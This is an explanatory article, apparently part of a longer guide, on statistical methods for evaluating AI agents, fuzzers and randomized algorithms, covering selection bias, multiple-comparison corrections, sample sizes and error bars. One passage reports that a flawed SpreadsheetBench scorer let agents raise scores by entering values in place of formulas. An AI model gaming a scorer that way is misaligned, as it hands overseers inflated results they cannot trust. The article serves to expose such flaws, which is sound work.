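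The same bias affects the choice between prompts, settings or trained models. Suppose ten versions of an agent have true scores with a standard deviation of one point, and the noise in each measured score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.5²), or 1.8 points, and the winner scores about 2.8 points above the average version. On average, only 1²/(1² + 1.5²), or 31%, of that lead is real, so the winner's true score is about 0.9 points above the average version's.

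Developers should report a fresh score for the winning system, from new tasks if the claim extends beyond the benchmark. A significance test on the results used to pick the winner does not help. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* points out that the studies it reviews run their tests on the same data they used to choose the settings.

Agent evolution repeats this selection in every round. Zeng and colleagues tested a selection procedure on Terminal-Bench with one run of each of two candidate changes. It picked the better change 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Better candidates existed, but each round kept the highest scorer, so the scores rose without the agents improving.

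Many of the reported gains that were far too large to be luck came from flaws in the scoring. For example, one version of SpreadsheetBench treated every formula as an empty cell, so an agent could raise its score a lot by entering values instead. On a set of benchmarks with such flaws, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points after Zeng and colleagues fixed the scoring.

A striking result should also be repeated before anyone builds on it. An earlier draft of *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training agents to use computers, based its most distinctive claim on a result of 0 out of 14. The study then repeated the same training update with five seeds, and the rate ranged from 0% to 86%. The exact 95% interval for 0 out of 14 extends only to 23%, because it accounts for chance in the 14 attempts but not for variation between trainings.

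### How many false positives do many comparisons produce?

In ten independent tests at the 5% significance level between equally good systems, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repeating a test as more data comes in raises the false positive rate in a similar way.

*Sample size calculations for the experimental comparison of multiple algorithms* (Campelo and Wanner, 2020) gives the example of five algorithms, which form ten pairs. The ten comparisons are not quite independent, because each algorithm appears in four of them. If all five algorithms are equally good and all pairs are equally noisy, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%. In the SMOTE review, 19 studies used uncorrected pairwise tests to compare the new method with a median of six competitors. With six such tests, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 26%.

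The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, K. Each test then has a false-positive rate of 0.05/K, and the chance of any false positive is at most the sum of these rates, 5%. Holm's correction gives the same guarantee but detects more real differences:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1), and so on.
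3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the differences before it count as significant.

To see why this works, suppose K₀ of the K comparisons are between equally good systems. Before its first false positive, the procedure has accepted only real differences, and there are at most K − K₀ of those. At least K₀ comparisons remain, so the threshold is at most 0.05/K₀. The chance that any of the K₀ equal pairs has a p-value that small is at most K₀ × 0.05/K₀, or 5%.

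Campelo and Wanner studied a scheduling algorithm with six types of move. They removed one or two types at a time and compared the resulting 21 variants with the full algorithm. Twelve differences were significant with Holm's correction. Based on their published p-values, 11 would have been significant with the Bonferroni correction and 14 with no correction.

### Sizing an experiment for several algorithms

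A stricter threshold requires more tasks. To be sure of the chosen power in every comparison, an experimenter can replace 0.05 with 0.05/K in the sample-size formula. For a smallest relevant difference of half a standard deviation and 80% power, one comparison requires 34 tasks. The 21 comparisons would require about 65, and comparing all 231 pairs of the 22 algorithms would require about 90. The number of tasks grows slowly because the threshold rises only from 1.96 to 3.7 standard errors.

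Campelo and Wanner usually prefer to set the average power across Holm's thresholds, which here range from 0.05/21 to 0.05. This reduced the requirement to 57 tasks but left only roughly 72% power at the strictest threshold. They used 57 of the 200 available tasks and kept the rest for later experiments. To allocate runs on each task, they extended Campelo and Takahashi's procedure to many algorithms by giving the next run to the algorithm that contributes most to the largest standard error.

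They recommend comparing a new algorithm only with each of its competitors, unless the experimenter needs a complete ranking. Leaderboards rank every system, which makes false positives more likely and leaves less power to detect a difference between any two systems. Even without correcting for multiple tests, Zhou and Wen could not distinguish most neighboring models on their leaderboard.

### Can an evaluation be too large?

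With enough data, any difference, however small, becomes statistically significant. Suppose two agents differ by 0.3 points on 250,000 tasks, with a standard error of 0.1 points. The p-value is 0.003, but few users would notice the difference.

Campelo and Takahashi recommend deciding in advance the smallest difference that matters, which removes the problem. If the developers have decided that only a gain of at least two points would justify switching agents, the 95% interval for this difference, from 0.1 to 0.5 points, shows that the gain is real but too small to matter. An interval from 2.4 to 5.0 would justify the switch, while one from 0.5 to 3.5 would show an improvement but leave the decision open.

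Statistical significance is not enough to make that decision, even when the evaluation is the right size. In an experiment with 80% power to detect a two-point gain, an observed gain of only 1.4 points is significant. To show that the true gain is at least two points, the whole confidence interval must lie above two, which requires more data or a larger gain.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which tests whether language models can report on their own computation, has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to make negligible effects statistically significant. The study therefore reports the smallest margin at which an equivalence test would succeed. For a positive difference, this margin is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which is about 0.46 points for the two agents above. Readers can compare it with the difference that matters to them, so the researchers don't have to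 choose one margin for everyone.

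## Which rules of thumb hold up?

Many evaluators choose their number of runs by convention instead of calculating it. The number of runs determines the smallest difference an experiment can detect. The table gives this difference, in standard deviations of the scores, for a t-test with 80% power comparing two systems that each have the stated number of independent runs. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for one system's success rate on a single task, in the worst case of a 50% rate. This column uses a formula that Noori, Valiante and colleagues (2025) derive in *A Statistical Analysis for Per-Instance Evaluation of Stochastic Optimizers*. Under that formula, a margin of ε requires about 1/ε² − 4 runs.

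| Runs of each system | Detectable difference (standard deviations) | Margin for a success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.1 | 38 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 33 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 27 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 20 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 17 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 3 |

Some shortcuts have a derivation that shows when they apply, such as the rule of three, Miller's 1,000 tasks and Wang's SE[A − B] ≈ SE[A], but most of the rules below have none.

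### Thirty runs per task

Research on optimization algorithms commonly uses 30 runs. Campelo and Takahashi call 30 and 50 the "standard" values, and Gjorgjieva and colleagues add 15 and 25. In *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) trace the number 30 to a rule of thumb that the t-test tolerates scores that don't follow a bell curve if each sample has at least 30 of them. They say that the rule comes from behavioral science and that they know of no evidence that it works for randomized algorithms in software engineering.

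Random testing, which feeds a program random inputs until one makes it fail, has a skewed outcome. If each input has a 1% chance of causing a failure, the number of inputs needed has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5. With 30 runs, a 95% t interval contains the true mean about 92% of the time, so the bell curve is a tolerable approximation even here. But the interval extends about 37 inputs on either side of the sample mean, which is too wide for most comparisons. The approximation is poor when 1% of runs take 100 times as long as the rest, because 30 runs have a 74% chance of including no long ones.

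In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) ran the fuzzers AFL and AFLFast 30 times each for 24 hours on several programs. On nm, a tool for inspecting compiled code, AFL found a median of 448 distinct crashes and AFLFast found 1,239. The p-value was below 10⁻¹³, which means the two sets of results hardly overlapped, and five runs of each would very probably have been enough to detect the difference. On gif2png, an image converter, the medians were 39 and 51, and the difference was not statistically significant even with 30 runs of each.

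### Three to five seeds

Researchers seem to train three to five models per method because of their budgets, since each seed requires another training run. Most of the Atari papers that Agarwal and colleagues reexamined used three or five runs. According to the table above, five training runs per method are enough only if the methods differ by about two standard deviations, and three are enough only if they differ by about three.

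That was true of PRISM but not of the models that reason in Greek. For those models, five training runs per recipe were enough to reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more, and the largest difference was 6.3 points.

With only three runs per system, some tests also cannot give a significant result, however large the difference. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, gives the example of one fuzzer that covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 parts of a program and another that covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. The Mann-Whitney test, the most common one in this field, uses only the order of the results. Six results can be divided between two fuzzers, three each, in 20 ways, and in two of these one fuzzer has the three highest results, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A t-test on the same numbers gives a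 p-value below one in a million, but it assumes that the results follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with three results.

Schloegel and colleagues recommend permutation or bootstrap tests instead. With three runs each, a permutation test doesn't help because it counts the same 20 splits. The bootstrap has no such limit, but Colas and colleagues found that it gives too many false alarms even with five training runs per group. With five runs each, the smallest Mann-Whitney p-value is 2/252, or 0.008. The result is then significant if the worse system wins at most two of the 25 possible pairings.

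### A thousand runs for randomized algorithms

Arcuri and Briand recommend running each algorithm at least 1,000 times on every problem. They say researchers who cannot do so should explain why and report how long the experiment took. If 30 runs took an hour in total, for example, stopping there is hard to justify. They argue that computing time is the only limit, because these experiments involve no human subjects. They also point to studies in which even 100 runs were too few to confirm a difference that the data seemed to show.

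Arcuri and Briand reviewed 107 full papers from 2009 in three software engineering venues and found 16 that used randomized algorithms. Half of these reported results from a single run, six used at least 30 runs, and only five used any statistical analysis.

A thousand runs are useful when success is rare. Noori and colleagues study measures such as R₉₉, the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of at least one success, which equals ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p) for a success rate p. If an optimizer solves a problem in five of 100 runs, the 95% interval for R₉₉ is 38 to 244, but with 50 successes in 1,000 runs it narrows to 68 to 119.

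The recommendation is practical for simulations that run quickly. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers methods that spread random test inputs evenly across the possible inputs. It found that 58% of the simulation papers used at least 1,000 runs, but only 19% of the papers with experiments on real programs did. Fuzzers usually take too long to run that many times. *FOX* (2024) ran each fuzzer on each program ten times, for 24 hours each time, which took more than five years of processor time, so a thousand runs would have taken more than 500 years.

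Even when runs take little compute, the rule suits only claims about individual problems. For the repair agent, 1,000 runs on each of ten tasks would give a population standard error of 10.6 points, while one run on each of 10,000 tasks would give 0.5 points.

Arcuri and Briand also want every paper to report the size of the difference, not only its significance.

### How many trials does a fuzzer need?

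Klees and colleagues asked for "sufficiently many trials" and a statistical test, but did not specify how many trials are enough. They used 30 themselves. Of the 32 fuzzing papers they surveyed, 17 did not report the number of trials, and 12 of the other 15 did not describe the variation between trials.

Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers from 2018 to 2023 and found that researchers interpreted "sufficiently many" trials as anything from three to 20. In 55% of the papers, at least one experiment had fewer than ten trials, and 63% of the papers used no statistical test. They recommend at least ten trials or a power analysis, and many more than ten trials if the new fuzzer is only slightly better. They also cite 2022 advice from Marcel Böhme and colleagues to run at least ten trials of 12 hours on each of ten programs, and preferably to double all three numbers.

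Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest about 20 trials of 12 hours, or ten for exploration, but say that this is not a universal rule (*Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery*, 2026). In their data, the fuzzer AFL++ found between one and 13 different bugs per trial in 20 trials on the same program. The table gives the share of 51 pairs of fuzzers for which they could tell which fuzzer was more consistent.

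| Trials | 6 hours | 12 hours | 23 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27% | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 25% | 49% | 55% |
| 20 | 33% | 65% | 67% |

About a third of the pairs remained unresolved even with 20 trials. For about the same total time, fewer but longer trials separated more pairs. Twenty six-hour trials separated 33% of them, ten 12-hour trials separated 49%, and five 23-hour trials separated 55%. These results concern consistency, which is harder to estimate than an average, so an evaluator who only wants to know which fuzzer finds more bugs may need fewer trials.

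Five trials are sometimes enough. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) found that using five trials instead of 20 left the benchmark scores and the conclusions about the fuzzers largely unchanged. But *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) found that even an evaluator who uses the recommended tests can be misled by too few trials or programs.

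More trials cannot correct for a time limit that is too short. In one of Klees and colleagues' experiments on nm, AFLFast was significantly ahead after six hours, with a median of four crashes to AFL's zero. After 24 hours, AFL was significantly ahead, by 14 to eight. The file a fuzzer starts from also affects the result. AFLFast's large lead on nm came from starting with an empty file. When the fuzzers started with a small valid program instead, their medians were 23 and 24.

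### Sixteen over d squared

In 1992, the statistician Robert Lehr published the rule that comparing two groups takes n ≈ 16/d² observations in each. Here d = δ/σ, where δ is the true difference between the groups and σ is the standard deviation of the observations. The rule comes from the sample-size formula for two independent groups, n = 15.7σ²/δ², with 15.7 rounded up to 16.

The rule is accurate when the groups are independent and d is at most about 1. For d = 0.5 it gives 64 per group, the same as the exact calculation for a t-test. For d = 1 it gives 16 instead of 17. For larger differences it gives too few. For d = 2, for example, it gives four instead of six, because it ignores the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from so few results.

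Lehr's rule also fails when the observations are paired. Campelo and Takahashi calculate d by dividing the mean difference between two algorithms on the same tasks by the standard deviation of those differences. For a d of 0.5, Lehr's rule gives 64 tasks, although 34 are enough. When observations share a source, the rule gives too small a number, which must be multiplied by the design effect.

A bigger danger is choosing d without converting it into points. Some researchers use d = 0.5 as a default "medium" effect, which always gives a sample size of 64 per group. For single pass/fail runs near 50%, half a standard deviation is 25 points, which most evaluators would notice without statistics. For whole-benchmark scores with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, half a standard deviation is 0.75 points, which may be too small to matter.

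### Stopping when the curve looks flat

In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) used a language model to rate the readability, organization and visual elements of 2,645 lecture board photographs from 56 university courses on a scale of 1 to 10. To decide how many times to score each image, they scored one image 5,000 times and drew random subsets of those scores in increasing sizes. They plotted the standard deviation for each subset size, which fell in proportion to 1/√n, and chose 50 runs because the curve was nearly flat beyond that point.

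Every 1/√n curve flattens in this way, and the point where it seems to flatten depends on the axes. A plot from 1 to 100 runs has the same shape as a plot from 100 to 10,000 runs whose vertical axis covers a tenth of the range. Someone who sees a plateau at 50 runs on the first plot would see it at 5,000 on the second.

The study reports how often each score occurred in the 5,000 runs, so the standard errors are easy to calculate. The readability score was 9 in 4,324 runs and 8 in the other 676, which gives a standard deviation of 0.34. The standard deviation for visual elements was 0.51.

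| Runs per image | Standard error, readability | Standard error, visual elements |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.048 | 0.072 |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.016 |

Whether 50 runs are enough depends on the size of the difference to be detected. Detecting a half-point difference in readability between two boards takes eight runs of each, while detecting a tenth of a point takes 184. For visual elements, detecting a tenth of a point takes 406, although the plot looks equally flat at 50 runs for both scores. The test image may also be unusually stable. Among images from 32 courses, the standard deviation of readability reached 12.8% of the average score. For an average of 7, that is about 0.9 points, and the same precision would take about seven times as many runs.

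For the study's main question, 50 runs per image were far more than necessary. The researchers averaged the scores of about 47 images per course and found a correlation of 0.43 between readability and students' ratings of clarity. Their regression results imply that average readability had a standard deviation of about 0.36 points across courses. Scoring each image once would have taken 2,645 runs instead of 132,250. If the other images' scores vary between runs as much as the test image's, this would have added a standard error of about 0.05 to each course's average and lowered the correlation by less than 0.01.

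Because there are only 56 courses, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.19 to 0.63, and more runs per image cannot narrow it. An accurate interval would probably be even wider, because only 18 lecturers taught the courses and the association seemed to come mainly from differences between lecturers.

### Do overlapping error bars mean no difference?

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap. If the scores are independent and each has a standard error of SE, each interval extends 1.96 SE in both directions, so the intervals overlap unless the scores differ by more than 3.92 SE. But the standard error of the difference is only √2 SE, so a difference of 2.77 SE is significant at the 5% level. When the intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals,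 not standard errors*.

Bars that show one standard error, by contrast, can separate even when the difference is not statistically significant. They stop overlapping once the scores differ by 2 SE, where the p-value is still 0.16.

Both errors can occur with repair agents that each run once on their own 500 tasks:

| Scores | Bars shown | What the reader sees | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 57% | 95% intervals, 45.6–54.4 and 52.7–61.3 | Overlap | 0.03 |
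| 50% and 55% | One standard error, 47.8–52.2 and 52.8–57.2 | Gap | 0.11 |

If the 95% intervals of two independent scores do not overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level, because the sum of the two standard errors is always larger than the standard error of the difference. A chart maker could also draw 83% intervals, with bars extending 1.39 standard errors either side of each score. If the two standard errors are equal, these bars touch exactly when the p-value is 0.05.

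Checking whether error bars overlap is not reliable when both systems run on the same tasks, because the bars do not show how strongly the scores are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference equals SE, so a difference of 1.96 SE is significant even though the 95% intervals overlap by half their width. Bars of one standard error are nearly right in this case, since they stop overlapping at a difference of 2 SE. With a correlation of 0.9, much smaller differences are significant. Arawjo suggests bars that fade gradually from the 95% to the 99.9% interval, which discourages all-or-nothing readings but still does not show the correlation. A chart meant for comparing two systems should show the difference itself, with a confidence interval.

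### What to calculate instead

In the table, σ is the standard deviation of one observation, δ is the smallest difference that matters, and the constants assume 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. With fewer than about ten observations per group, the t distribution raises the numbers slightly.

| Rule | What it assumes | What to check first | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 runs per task | Averages of 30 follow a bell curve, and differences below 0.74 standard deviations don't matter | Skewness and standard deviation of the scores | 15.7σ²/δ² runs of each system |
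| Three to five seeds | The methods differ by at least two or three standard deviations | Standard deviation between trainings, σ_t | 15.7σ_t²/δ² trainings of each method |
| 1,000 runs (Arcuri and Briand) | Runs are cheap, and the claim concerns individual tasks | Cost of a run, and variance between tasks | 1/ε² − 4 runs for a margin of ε on a success rate; more tasks for a claim about a population |
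| 10 to 20 fuzzing trials | The fuzzers differ by about one standard deviation, and their ranking has settled by the time limit | Variation between trials, and results over time | A power simulation based on pilot trials |
| 16/d² per group | Two independent groups of equal size and variance | Pairing, related tasks, and the value of d in points | 7.85V/δ², with V for the actual design, times any design effect |
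| Stop when the curve looks flat | The plot's scale happens to match the precision needed | The standard error that the decision requires | (σ ÷ required standard error)² runs |
| Overlapping bars mean no difference | The bars show the uncertainty of the difference | What the bars represent, and whether the systems share tasks | A confidence interval for the difference, paired if they share tasks |
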